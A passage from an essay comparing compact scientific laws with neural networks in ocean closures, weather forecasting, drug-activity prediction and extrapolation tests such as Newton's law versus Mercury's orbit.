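### Accurate formulas and unstable simulations

Zanna and Bolton (2020), in *Data-driven equation discovery of ocean mesoscale closures*, used sparse regression to find formulas for the effect of eddies too small for an ocean model to represent. The method starts with a library of possible terms, such as products of velocity gradients, and repeatedly drops those whose coefficients are too uncertain. The resulting formula for the stress closely matched the nonlinear gradient model, which researchers had derived by hand in the 1970s.

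The wind example illustrates the idea behind that model. If velocity changes at a constant rate s across a cell of width Δ, the average of its square exceeds the square of its average by s²Δ²/12. In the example, sΔ is 4, so the difference is 16/12, the missing 1.33. The general formula sums over the directions k, using the average velocities that the model tracks.

τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12) Σₖ (∂uᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂uⱼ/∂xₖ)

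The 1/12 comes from the averaging method, not from the fluid's properties, so Jakhar and colleagues recovered the same formula from simulations of two-dimensional turbulence at different Reynolds numbers and of fluid heated from below. The formula's predictions usually had a correlation above 0.95 with the true stress.

Every coarse simulation that used the formula became unstable. A simulation feeds the result of each step into the next, so a small systematic error can grow. In two-dimensional turbulence, the formula implies that no kinetic energy passes between the large-scale flow and the small eddies at any point, whereas in a real flow energy passes both ways. In the heated fluid, the formula handled kinetic energy fairly well but was poor at predicting the transfer of potential energy from small eddies back to the large-scale flow (backscatter). The Smagorinsky formula matches the true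 stress much less closely, but simulations that use it are stable because it always removes energy.

Zanna and Bolton had run into the same problem. Their formula gave stable simulations only after they weakened its output, and a neural network with built-in physical constraints was more stable. In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023), Pavel Perezhogin and colleagues smoothed the formula's output instead. According to Zanna, this version reduced errors in average currents and in energy when used in an ocean model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory.

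A better way of choosing the formula produced a more complete solution in two dimensions. In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) gave a sparse regression program 930 possible terms and 100 snapshots of each flow. When they judged formulas only by how well they reproduced the stress, the old unstable formula best balanced accuracy and length. The program added one more term when they also required the formula to transfer energy correctly.

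(Δ⁴/288) Σₖₗ (∂²uᵢ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)(∂²uⱼ/∂xₖ∂xₗ)

This is the next term in the same series expansion, so it could have been derived by hand decades earlier. The team suggests that nobody did so because researchers had not understood why the shorter formula failed and had mostly added extra viscosity instead. With the new term, the correlation with the true stress rose to about 0.99, and the formula captured around 62% of the average energy transfer. Simulations using the formula reproduced rare, intense eddies better than simulations with extra viscosity. They were stable only if the grid was fine enough to capture about 80% of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of how strongly it swirls. Coarse ocean models may not meet that condition.

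Choosing from the Pareto front would have given researchers the wrong formula here, because the missing term hardly changed the error on stored data, but the simulation didn't run without it. Comparing a formula with a network by their error on stored data can mislead in the same way. Some networks have also produced stable and accurate simulations of two-dimensional turbulence, so instability isn't unique to either kind of closure.

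In 2023, Andrew Ross and colleagues compared formulas with neural networks in a simplified two-layer ocean. They combined symbolic regression with ordinary regression and chose some terms by hand. According to Grundner and colleagues, the resulting formula performed about as well as neural networks on various measures and generalised better, but it relied on high-order derivatives that a climate model may not be able to calculate. *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) notes that Ross and colleagues also tested five definitions of the missing term. The choice of definition matters because the "true" stress depends on how researchers average the high-resolution simulation. Jakhar and colleagues could not find a formula when they used one common method, a sharp cutoff that removes all small scales.

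An equation search can also miss part of a closure because of limits in the data. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) compares an equation learned from an ocean simulation with a theoretical one that depends explicitly on time. The search missed this dependence because the stored snapshots were too far apart. Neither closure has yet been run in an ocean model.

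### Forecasting without solving the equations

A conventional weather model applies the fluid equations and dozens of closures in steps of a few minutes. A learned forecasting model uses the current state of the whole atmosphere to predict the state 6 or 12 hours later in a single calculation. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 20 to 40 steps. Once trained, the model produces a forecast in minutes or less on one processor, so it is a shortcut in the same sense as AlphaFold2.

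The first global models of this kind were fairly weak. Beucler and colleagues describe networks from 2019 and 2020 (about 200,000 and 700,000 parameters) that beat a coarse physical model for forecasts of less than a week. The networks also beat two simple baselines, the seasonal average and the assumption that the weather will stay the same. By 2022, Google DeepMind's GraphCast (37 million parameters) and Huawei's Pangu-Weather (256 million) rivalled the best single forecasts from physical models.

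ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own neural network, AIFS, in February 2025, alongside those from its physical model. It reported that AIFS was more accurate on many measures, by up to 20%. Forecasters estimate how likely different outcomes are by running an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, generates such ensembles. When they tested it on the weather of 2019, it was more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and time ahead.

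The ensemble result is more convincing than many earlier ones because a network trained to minimise squared error can score well by blurring its forecast. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of 0 if right and 200 if wrong, or 100 on average. A forecast of 5 mm for both towns always has an error of 50, although that outcome will never happen. GenCast instead generates several possible outcomes, and its score depends on whether they have the right spread.

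This lead over physical models doesn't directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a legible theory, because ECMWF's model is only partly legible. Its fluid equations can be followed, but its predictions also depend on many jointly tuned closures, and few people could trace a forecast error to one of them. Nobody has a short formula for tomorrow's weather to use in the comparison instead. The growth from hundreds of thousands of parameters to hundreds of millions suggests that the useful regularities may need long descriptions. However, the designs and training data improved at the same time, and GraphCast did well with about a seventh as many parameters as Pangu-Weather. Physical models have also kept an advantage in forecasting record-breaking extremes.

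The learned models still depend on physical ones for their data. Satellites, balloons and weather stations measure only part of the atmosphere, so ECMWF fills the gaps by taking a short forecast from its physical model and correcting it to fit the latest observations. If the forecast for a place is 10°C, a thermometer there reads 12°C, and both are equally reliable, the corrected value is 11°C. Where there are no instruments nearby, the value comes mostly from the forecast. The corrected forecast is called an analysis, and ERA5 consists of decades of these analyses.

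GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS learned from ERA5. They can outperform the physical model that helped produce it because the observations in each analysis correct some of that model's errors, and a network can learn the corrections. A network trained only on the physical model's own forecasts would learn the errors too. AIFS also needs a new analysis to start each forecast, so ECMWF runs its physical model to produce one.

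## Predicting drug activity, from Hansch equations to deep learning

Quantum mechanics governs how drug molecules behave, but for most of the twentieth century nobody could use it to calculate how strongly a compound would act on a protein. Medicinal chemists instead fitted models to compounds they had already tested. These models, which predict a compound's effect from its structure, are called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs). The first were equations short enough to work out by hand, and many recent ones are neural networks.

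### The Hansch equation

In the 1930s the chemist Louis Hammett studied how replacing a hydrogen atom on a benzene ring with another group shifts the balance of a reaction elsewhere on the molecule. *Experimental Quantum Chemistry* gives his rule for the size of the shift.

log K = log K₀ + ρσ

K₀ and K are the reaction's equilibrium constants before and after the change. The constant σ measures how strongly the new group pulls electrons out of the ring, and ρ measures how sensitive the reaction is to that pull. In the 1960s Corwin Hansch and Toshio Fujita added a term for fat solubility and applied the idea to drugs.

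log(1/C) = a + bπ − cπ² + ρσ

C is the concentration that produces a chosen effect, so each extra unit of log(1/C) means a compound is ten times more potent. To measure fat solubility, chemists shake a compound with water and octanol, an oily alcohol, and divide its concentration in the octanol by its concentration in the water. If adding a group raises this ratio from 100 to 1,000, the group's π is log 1,000 − log 100, or 1. The equation includes a squared term because a drug needs some fat solubility to cross cell membranes, but with too much it stays in them. Potency therefore peaks at π = b/2c.

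Suppose a chemist has tested a dozen compounds that differ only in the group at one position on a ring, and has fitted this equation:

log(1/C) = 5 + 1.2π − 0.4π² + 0.8σ

The equation is invented, but the table uses standard values of π and σ.

| Group | π | σ | Predicted log(1/C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Methyl | 0.56 | −0.17 | 5.41 |
| Chlorine | 0.71 | 0.23 | 5.83 |
| *tert*-Butyl | 1.98 | −0.20 | 5.65 |
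| Trifluoromethyl | 0.88 | 0.54 | 6.18 |

The best π is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. *tert*-Butyl is past that point and also pushes electrons into the ring, which lowers potency here. The trifluoromethyl compound has a predicted potency about 15 times that of the hydrogen compound, so it is the obvious one to try next if the chemist hasn't already made it. If it were weak, the chemist might suspect that the group was too big for the protein's pocket and add a term for size to the equation.

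Real equations can be even shorter. *2D- and 3D-QSAR studies of a series of benzopyranes* reports one with a single input for 35 related compounds that block P-glycoprotein, a protein that pumps drugs out of cells. That input, the area of each molecule's water-repelling surface, explained 67% of the variation in potency, and 63% when the researchers predicted each compound's potency using an equation fitted to the other 34.

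Other equations are harder to trust. *2D-QSAR and 3D-QSAR/CoMSIA Studies* reports an equation with six fitted numbers for 21 compounds. It explained 91% of the variation in the data used to fit it, while one check on its predictions gave 61% and another 94%. The equation is easy to read, but it doesn't fit Hansch's membrane explanation. Its squared terms for fat solubility have positive coefficients, so potency has a minimum where his reasoning would put a peak.

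### Adding up the groups

Spencer Free and James Wilson proposed an even simpler model in 1964. It gives each chemical group at each position a fixed contribution and adds up the contributions.

log(1/C) = base value + sum of the contributions of the groups present

With five possible groups at each of three positions, a chemist could make 125 compounds. The model describes them all with only 13 numbers: a base value for one reference compound and four contributions per position. In principle, 13 well-chosen measurements would be enough to predict the activity of the other 112 compounds. But the model can't predict the effect of a group that nobody has tested, whereas the Hansch equation can if tables list the group's π and σ.

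*Synthesis and structure–activity relationships for some novel diflapolin derivatives with benzimidazole subunit* used an additive Free–Wilson model for compounds that block an enzyme called soluble epoxide hydrolase. The model's typical error was 0.14 log units, a factor of about 1.4, and in it one chemical group increased potency 50-fold. The team also tried docking, in which a program fits each molecule into the protein's pocket and scores the fit, but found no correlation between the scores and measured activity. This comparison favors the Free–Wilson model, because its error was calculated on the same measurements the team had used to fit it.

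### Families and activity cliffs

These equations work within a family because most things stay the same from one compound to the next. If every compound binds in the same pocket in the same way, a small change to one part shifts the binding energy by a roughly fixed amount, and log potency shifts with it. The constant term covers everything the compounds share. For this reason, when *Updating Reaction Mechanistic Domains for Skin Sensitization* looked for a Hammett-type relation among chemicals that cause skin allergies, it used only the seven with the same arrangement of groups on a single benzene ring.

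A compound from another family may bind in a different place or orientation, and then the old constants no longer apply. "The group at position 7" is also undefined for a molecule without that ring. Even a small structural difference can matter. The two P-glycoprotein blockers for which the surface-area equation was off by more than a factor of ten belonged to the same subseries, whose atoms are connected in the same order as in its counterpart but arranged differently in space.

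An equation sometimes fails within a family of compounds. An activity cliff is a pair of very similar compounds with very different potencies, as when one extra methyl group bumps into the wall of the pocket. The Hansch equation is smooth, so it predicts similar potencies for both. A Free–Wilson model can represent the cliff once somebody has measured it, but can't predict it.

Neural networks have trouble with activity cliffs too. MoleculeACE, one of the benchmarks used in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025), measures how well models predict these cliffs on about 30 protein targets. In the 2022 study that introduced it, all the methods predicted cliffs poorly, and models using chemists' hand-designed descriptions of molecules did better than deep networks.

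### Random forests and the Merck competition

By the 2000s, drug companies wanted predictions for whole collections of compounds that had no shared core on which to define positions. They described each molecule by thousands of small features, such as whether it has a nitrogen atom four bonds from an oxygen. Random forests worked well with so many inputs and became the standard method.

In 2012 the drug company Merck ran a public competition on 15 of its own data sets, each with about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. Ma, Sheridan and colleagues report in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships* that the winning entry, which combined neural networks with two other methods, raised the average R² from 0.42 for a random forest to 0.49. In their follow-up, they got an average of 0.496 from neural networks alone, against 0.423 for the forest, and the networks were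 better on 13 of the 15 sets. The team had used the test results to choose the networks' settings, which may have inflated the 0.496, but networks with fairly arbitrary settings still beat the forest by 0.043 on average.

The gain was useful, though both methods left about half the variation unexplained. But the gain doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a legible theory, because neither a forest of 100 trees nor a network with millions of weights is legible.

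Deep learning also won the Tox21 toxicity challenge in 2015. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* notes that most researchers kept using hand-designed molecular features after the win.

### How the data are split

Suppose a company has made 100 compounds on each of ten chemical cores, or scaffolds. If a researcher holds back a random fifth of the compounds to test a model, each test compound has about 80 close relatives in the training data. If the researcher holds back two whole scaffolds instead, the test compounds have no close relatives there. Ma and colleagues split their data by date, training on the first 75% of compounds assayed and predicting the rest, because chemists use these models to predict compounds they haven't assayed yet.

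Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, compared four kinds of model on 26 properties, splitting the data randomly, by scaffold, and by broader clusters of similar structures. Classical methods, mostly random forests and similar tree-based models, were best in 47.4% of 156 comparisons. Networks pretrained on molecules written as text were best in 28.8%, and networks that treat a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds were best in 21.8%. The classical methods were strongest on random splits, while the networks were more competitive on some of the harder ones. The networks were more competitive partly because each was scored at the point in training where it did best on the test data, and they were best less often without that advantage. Many of the differences between models were too small to be decisive.

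The most legible models in the study won the other three comparisons (1.9%). To build them, Guo and Ding asked two large language models to write rules that add or subtract points for particular chemical features, rather like a Free–Wilson model for all of chemistry. Adding rules learned from the training data often helped, but rarely enough to beat the fitted models.

Blind challenges, like CASP for protein structures, are a fairer test. *A Computational Community Blind Challenge on Pan-Coronavirus Drug Discovery Data*, by MacDermott-Opeskin, Scheen and colleagues, describes one organised by the ASAP Discovery consortium and its partners. Entrants used about 1,000 tested compounds to predict how strongly others block an enzyme that two coronaviruses need to multiply. The top five entries on the leaderboard, Polaris' *Antiviral Drug Discovery 2025*, had average errors of 0.509 to 0.522 log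 units, a factor of a little over three. Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* describes errors of about this size as within normal experimental variability, so a better model might not have scored much higher.

The gaps were wider in predicting how the body would absorb and process the compounds, where the top five entries had errors from 0.224 to 0.277. *Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge* describes the third-place entry, which focused on the choice of molecular features rather than a complex network design. Its error was about 20% higher than the winner's.

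A larger challenge on such properties, announced in OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* (2025), closed in January 2026. It drew over 370 teams and used more than 7,000 compounds, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). Two of the top teams, from Merck and the separate German company Merck KGaA, concluded that models pretrained on large amounts of other data consistently did better. Their conclusion supports deep learning more strongly than Guo and Ding's results do, although both teams had chosen such models.

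### Calculating how strongly a drug binds

Free-energy perturbation is another way to compare related compounds, based on physics. A computer simulates the protein, the drug and the surrounding water, and gradually turns one drug into another, which is possible only in a simulation. It does this once in the protein's pocket and once in water alone. If the change takes 3.0 kilocalories per mole in water but only 1.6 in the pocket, the second drug binds more strongly by 1.4 kilocalories per mole, which is about a tenfold increase in affinity. The method needs no measurements of similar compounds, but it requires a good starting structure, an accurate force field and a great deal of computation.

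Boltz-2, a neural network that Saro Passaro and colleagues released in 2025, predicts both how a drug sits in a protein and how strongly it binds. *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) describes it as approaching the accuracy of free-energy perturbation while running over 1,000 times faster. In *ToolMol* (2026), Boltz-2's predictions for 32 compounds that bind the cancer target c-MET correlated with free-energy calculations at an r² of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for docking. These figures measure agreement with other calculations, which could themselves be wrong.

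Boltz-2 also does well in tests against experiments, but these tests are easier than they seem. On a benchmark assembled for free-energy methods, its published predictions correlate at 0.62 with measured binding. *STORM* (2026) reports 0.58 for a set of models that use no three-dimensional structures, and 0.51 for models that receive no information about the protein. Larger molecules often bind more strongly whatever the target, which may explain much of these results. The STORM team improved Boltz-2's own predictions on all four benchmarks by adjusting them for molecular weight.

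Predictions may be less reliable for unfamiliar targets. AlphaFold 3 tended to keep ATP in its binding pocket even after researchers had altered the pocket, and Boltz-2 might make similar mistakes. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 on four targets with a model that used only the drugs' structures. The models agreed on only one target, whose compounds closely resembled some in the public archive of protein structures. The disagreements don't show which model was wrong, so a chemist has little reason to rely on either without new measurements.

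Free-energy calculations should have an advantage on such targets, since they don't depend on training data from similar ones. That advantage shrinks if users cut the simulations short to save computation. *El Agente Fármaco*, an AI system that runs these calculations itself, simulates only 5 to 10 picoseconds at a time by default, whereas researchers normally run such simulations for nanoseconds.

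### Many short equations

A readable equation is probably about as accurate as a neural network for a small series of compounds. The one-input equation for P-glycoprotein had a typical error of 0.48 log units. If potency measurements vary by about half a log unit, a network could hardly do much better, and it would have only 35 compounds to learn from. Nobody seems to have tried one on that series, so this is an inference from the measurement noise and the small dataset.

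A study of larger data sets suggests why the old equations did so well. Blopig's *Predicting ADME Properties with Machine Learning*, a 2026 post on an Oxford research group's blog, tested which of 48 molecular features mattered most in predicting how the body handles a drug. Just two of them gave an average R² of 0.36, compared with 0.42 for all 48. One describes how a molecule's surface contributes to fat solubility and the other how electric charge is spread over it, which are close to Hansch's π and σ. But each feature consists of several numbers, and the model combining them was a large set of decision trees, so the result isn't a two-term equation.

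The post also reported that random forests matched or beat the other methods when training data were scarce. In the company study that the post was meant to reproduce, the best models beat the forest. That study had up to seven times as many compounds and split them by date, so comparing the two studies can't show which difference mattered more.

A single readable equation for a company's whole collection of molecules would probably lose a lot of accuracy, because its constants would have to suit molecules that bind in quite different ways. Chemists can instead fit a separate short equation to each series, which keeps every equation legible, but each new series needs a dozen or more measurements before its equation can predict anything. A network trained on the rest of the collection can give a rough estimate of activity before chemists make the first compound in the new series.

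## Do compact laws predict better outside the data they were fitted to?

A Hansch equation usually fails on compounds from a new series, but scientists have used Newton's law of gravitation far beyond the few planets and moons he knew. Many people expect compact laws in general to stay accurate, like Newton's, in conditions where a neural network goes wrong. If they do, that could matter more than a network's higher accuracy on ordinary test data.

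### Why short laws might extrapolate well

Suppose a student hangs weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms on a spring that stretches by 2 cm per kilogram, and measures each stretch with a typical error of 0.1 cm. The student could fit the data with a one-constant law, stretch = k × weight, or with a four-constant cubic curve that passes through every point. At 2.5 kilograms, in the middle of the data, both predict well, with typical errors of about 0.05 cm for the law and 0.08 cm for the curve. At 8 kilograms, where the true stretch is 16 cm, the law's typical error is 0.15 cm and the curve's is about 12 cm. The curve's extra constants fitted the measurement errors, and the effect of those errors on its predictions grows rapidly outside the range of the data.

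A formula with built-in symmetry, such as one whose predicted energy stays the same when all the atoms rotate together, is also less able to fit chance patterns in the data. But this advantage isn't unique to compact laws, since a neural network can have the same symmetry built in, as Behler and Parrinello's did.

Having few constants doesn't help if the law has the wrong form. A spring stops obeying the simple law when it stretches too far. If that happens at 6 kilograms, the student's prediction for 8 kilograms will be wrong, however precisely the four measurements determine k. Those measurements won't show the problem.

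### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting away from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's law. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the law was right and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the drift. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

Le Verrier later tried the same reasoning on Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly round the orbit, and in 1859 he reported that the known planets could not account for all of this movement. By modern measurements, the unexplained part is 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter was orbiting inside Mercury's path. Several people claimed to have seen a planet there, which became known as Vulcan, but nobody confirmed a sighting. In 1915, Albert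 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the rest of the movement without an extra planet.

extra movement per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury, the formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits in a century. For Uranus, which is about 50 times as far from the sun, it gives only 0.002 arcseconds per century. Newton's law was therefore accurate enough to find Neptune but not to explain Mercury's orbit, and Le Verrier had no way of knowing this in advance.

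Adding a constant to Newton's law could account for Mercury's orbit but not the moon's. In 1894, Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would explain Mercury's orbit if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same change would move the moon's closest point to the earth by about 139 extra arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion ruled out in 1903. Hall had chosen his number to fit Mercury, whereas every quantity in Einstein's formula came from other measurements.

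The rigidity of Newton's law also helped astronomers notice that something was wrong. A flexible model fitted to Mercury's past positions could have absorbed the 43 arcseconds without anyone realising that the discrepancy needed an explanation.

### One feature against hundreds

Newton's law is an exceptionally good theory, so its record is a poor guide to how well an ordinary short formula will predict. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared very simple formulas with black-box models on nine data sets of 158 to 4,175 examples. Six data sets covered properties of materials and molecules, such as melting temperature and the strength of concrete. The other three covered the weight of fish, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and the noise from an aircraft wing.

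To build each formula, a program raised the inputs to various powers or took their logarithms, then multiplied between two and five of the results together at random. It did this 500,000 times and kept the product that correlated best with the outcome on a separate part of the data. The final model was a straight line with that product as its only input. This was one of the products for concrete:

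√cement × age^(1/4) / (√fine aggregate × water^(3/2))

A builder can see from this that concrete gets stronger with more cement and more time to set, and weaker with more water. The black boxes, a random forest and a small neural network, used all the original inputs.

For the interpolation test, the team held back a random tenth of the examples. For the extrapolation test, a clustering program put examples with similar inputs into 3 to 10 groups. The team used each whole group for training, choosing the formula or testing, so the models had to make predictions for a group missing from their training data. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect predictions, and an error of 1 means the model's typical error equals the spread of the test outcomes.

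| | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, single-feature linear models | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Median error, black boxes | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Comparisons won by the linear models | 13% | about 40% |

The linear models had twice the black boxes' error in interpolation but only about 5% more in extrapolation. The gap nearly closed because the black boxes became much worse, and the linear models did not extrapolate well either. An error of 0.81 means a model explains only about a third of the variation.

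The linear models almost always did best in the extrapolation tests on fish weight and on the heat capacity of molecules. In both cases, the program had found a product of variables that closely tracked the outcome. A fish's weight depends mainly on its volume, so a compact law for fish weight probably exists, and the program came close to finding it.

The comparison somewhat favours the formulas. Muckley and colleagues left the black boxes on their default settings, and they chose each formula using groups of examples that were never given to the black boxes. But a single product is about as simple as a theory can be, and a formula with a few more terms might have done better.

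### New lotteries and new people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) examines why a short theory might work better in a new setting. It uses data from 14 published papers on how 44 groups of people valued two-outcome lotteries. Prospect theory was 95% complete on this kind of data.

A model's transfer error is its error on a new group after researchers fit it to a different group. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so Andrews and colleagues divided the transfer error by the lowest error any of their models achieved when fitted directly to the new group.

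normalised transfer error = error after fitting to another group / lowest error after fitting to the new group itself

A score of 1 means the model predicts the new group as well as if it had been trained on that group, and a score of 3 means its error is three times as large.

When fitted and tested on the same group, a random forest and another flexible method each beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small, with prospect theory's error averaging only 6% higher than the forest's. Testing the models on a new group had a much larger effect. Across all pairs of groups, the middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. The forest sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but when it transferred badly, its errors were much larger.

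The forest's main difficulty was with new lotteries, rather than with the quirks of a new group of people. Andrews and colleagues compared the forest with prospect theory on 30 groups from a single study, nearly all of whom had valued the same 27 lotteries. The two models' ranges of transfer error were then indistinguishable.

In a simplified example from the paper, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $3 to someone. Researchers fit two models to that answer: a decision tree and expected utility theory, an older theory that here has one constant for how much people dislike risk. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 1/10 and $10 otherwise. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3, although the lottery never pays less than $10. Expected utility theory predicts nearly $11 because it specifies how prizes and probabilities combine.

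The forest did worst when its training lotteries varied least. In three of the groups, the two prizes stayed fixed and only the probabilities changed. When the team trained on one of these, the forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

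A network can also predict a system accurately but fail on a new question about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position in ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. On solar systems outside its training data, it explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

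In Newton's theory, a planet's future path depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and the sun. Vafa and colleagues designed a probe to test whether the network had learned to rely on the state. They retrained copies of the network on 100 small artificial data sets, in which each answer was a simple function of the state, and examined the predictions for other cases. The probe checks whether a model gives similar answers for similar states, as a model that relied on the state would. It doesn't measure accuracy, because many functions could fit so few examples. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

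The team also retrained the network to predict gravitational force, giving it the correct force at some points. They then used PySR to look for a formula that matched the network's predictions elsewhere. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. PySR did recover Newton's law on all five samples from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that was given the true state.

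The particular formulas mean little, because PySR returns its best attempt even when no short formula fits well. The task may also have been partly impossible, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. Nobody could work out the mass, and therefore the force, from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still didn't recover the law.

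The test solar systems came from the same source as the training systems, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would predict orbits badly in unusual ones. It also doesn't show that networks can't learn gravity. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation.

Predicting positions requires only orbits like the ones Kepler described, so the network could do well in training without representing forces. Newton's law gives both positions and forces from the same formula. A test that measures only errors in position would not detect this advantage.

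### Record-breaking weather

The equations of fluid flow apply to record-breaking weather as much as to ordinary weather, but a learned model has only a few decades of past weather to learn from. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests how this limit affects FourCastNet, a neural network from Nvidia. A "gray swan" is a possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

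Sun and colleagues trained several versions of the network on weather from 1979 to 2015. For some versions, they removed cyclones of Category 3 and above from the data, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones, the most severe kind, from 2018 to 2023. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. When trained without any strong cyclones, the network could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, but Sun and colleagues found that it showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after training on them in another.

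*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses real record-breaking events instead of removing data. It compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on record heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. The data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, according to Physics World. The physical model was more accurate. Zhang explains in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that learned models tend to stay within the extremes of their training data, as if they had "an implicit ceiling".

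All three learned models produce a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has a one in ten chance of reaching a record 42°C and will otherwise reach 38°C. The average is 38.4°C. A model that always forecasts 42°C looks perfect if researchers examine only record-breaking days, although it raises nine false alarms for every record.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the scoring method can change how models rank. ECMWF's model forecasts records much more often than the learned models do, which helps it when researchers score only the records that happened. Learned models generally score better when false alarms are penalised more heavily than misses. The forecasts contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026)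 recalibrated the forecasts before scoring them and found that learned models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds.

Newer learned models produce ensembles, which allows a fairer comparison with ECMWF's physical ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models were better at forecasting record-breaking heat over land, in every region and at every lead time it considered. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026) also finds that learned models are better at forecasting values beyond local records for most of the variables it examines.

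The physical ensemble is still better at predicting the strength of a cyclone's winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested three learned models on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met the study's criteria. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while the physical ensemble came closer. Some of this error may come from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, but further training on ECMWF's operational analyses did not remove the error.

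### When new conditions are not really new

Record-breaking weather in one place is often ordinary elsewhere. An afternoon hot enough to break London's heat record would be unremarkable in Seville, and a global model is trained on data from both cities. This may be why learned models can forecast local records, and why some of what FourCastNet learned about cyclones in one ocean carried over to another.

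The same problem affects tests on materials. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), Kangming Li and colleagues argued that most tests researchers describe as out of distribution measure interpolation. In a typical test, researchers remove every compound containing a certain element, train a model on the rest and use it to predict the properties of the removed compounds. Many models did well, including some based on decision trees, but most of the test compounds resembled compounds in the training data. Lanthanum and the elements next to it, for example, are so alike chemically that a model can learn a good deal about one from the others. When the test compounds were unlike the training data, the models did badly, and more data or longer training helped little or made the predictions worse.

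Similarly, some of Muckley and colleagues' extrapolation tests may have been easier than the name suggests, because a clustering program can separate a group whose inputs lie between those of other groups.

A compact law is most likely to have an advantage when the data cover a narrow range and the law's form still holds outside it. The lotteries with fixed prizes meet both conditions, as do the short copper formulas, which predicted the energies of surfaces absent from their data. More varied data can remove the advantage, as happened when the networks overtook the cloud-cover formula on ERA5.

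Nobody can collect data from conditions that have not yet occurred, such as the weather of a much warmer world, so scientists can't check whether a law still holds there. They have to judge its form on other grounds, such as whether it follows from a well-tested theory or has already accurately predicted observations that it was not fitted to.

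## Mechanisms as understanding without equations

Most of the legible theories compared with neural networks so far have been formulas. Biologists more often explain something by describing its parts and what each part does, as when they explain the heart as a pump. If such descriptions count as theories, a domain can be legible without having a compact law, and the accuracy lost by using a legible theory depends on how well the descriptions predict.

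### Parts and what they do

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are parts, such as proteins, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding to one another. A complete description shows how each stage produces the next, so if biologists know that A leads to B but not how, the explanation has a gap.

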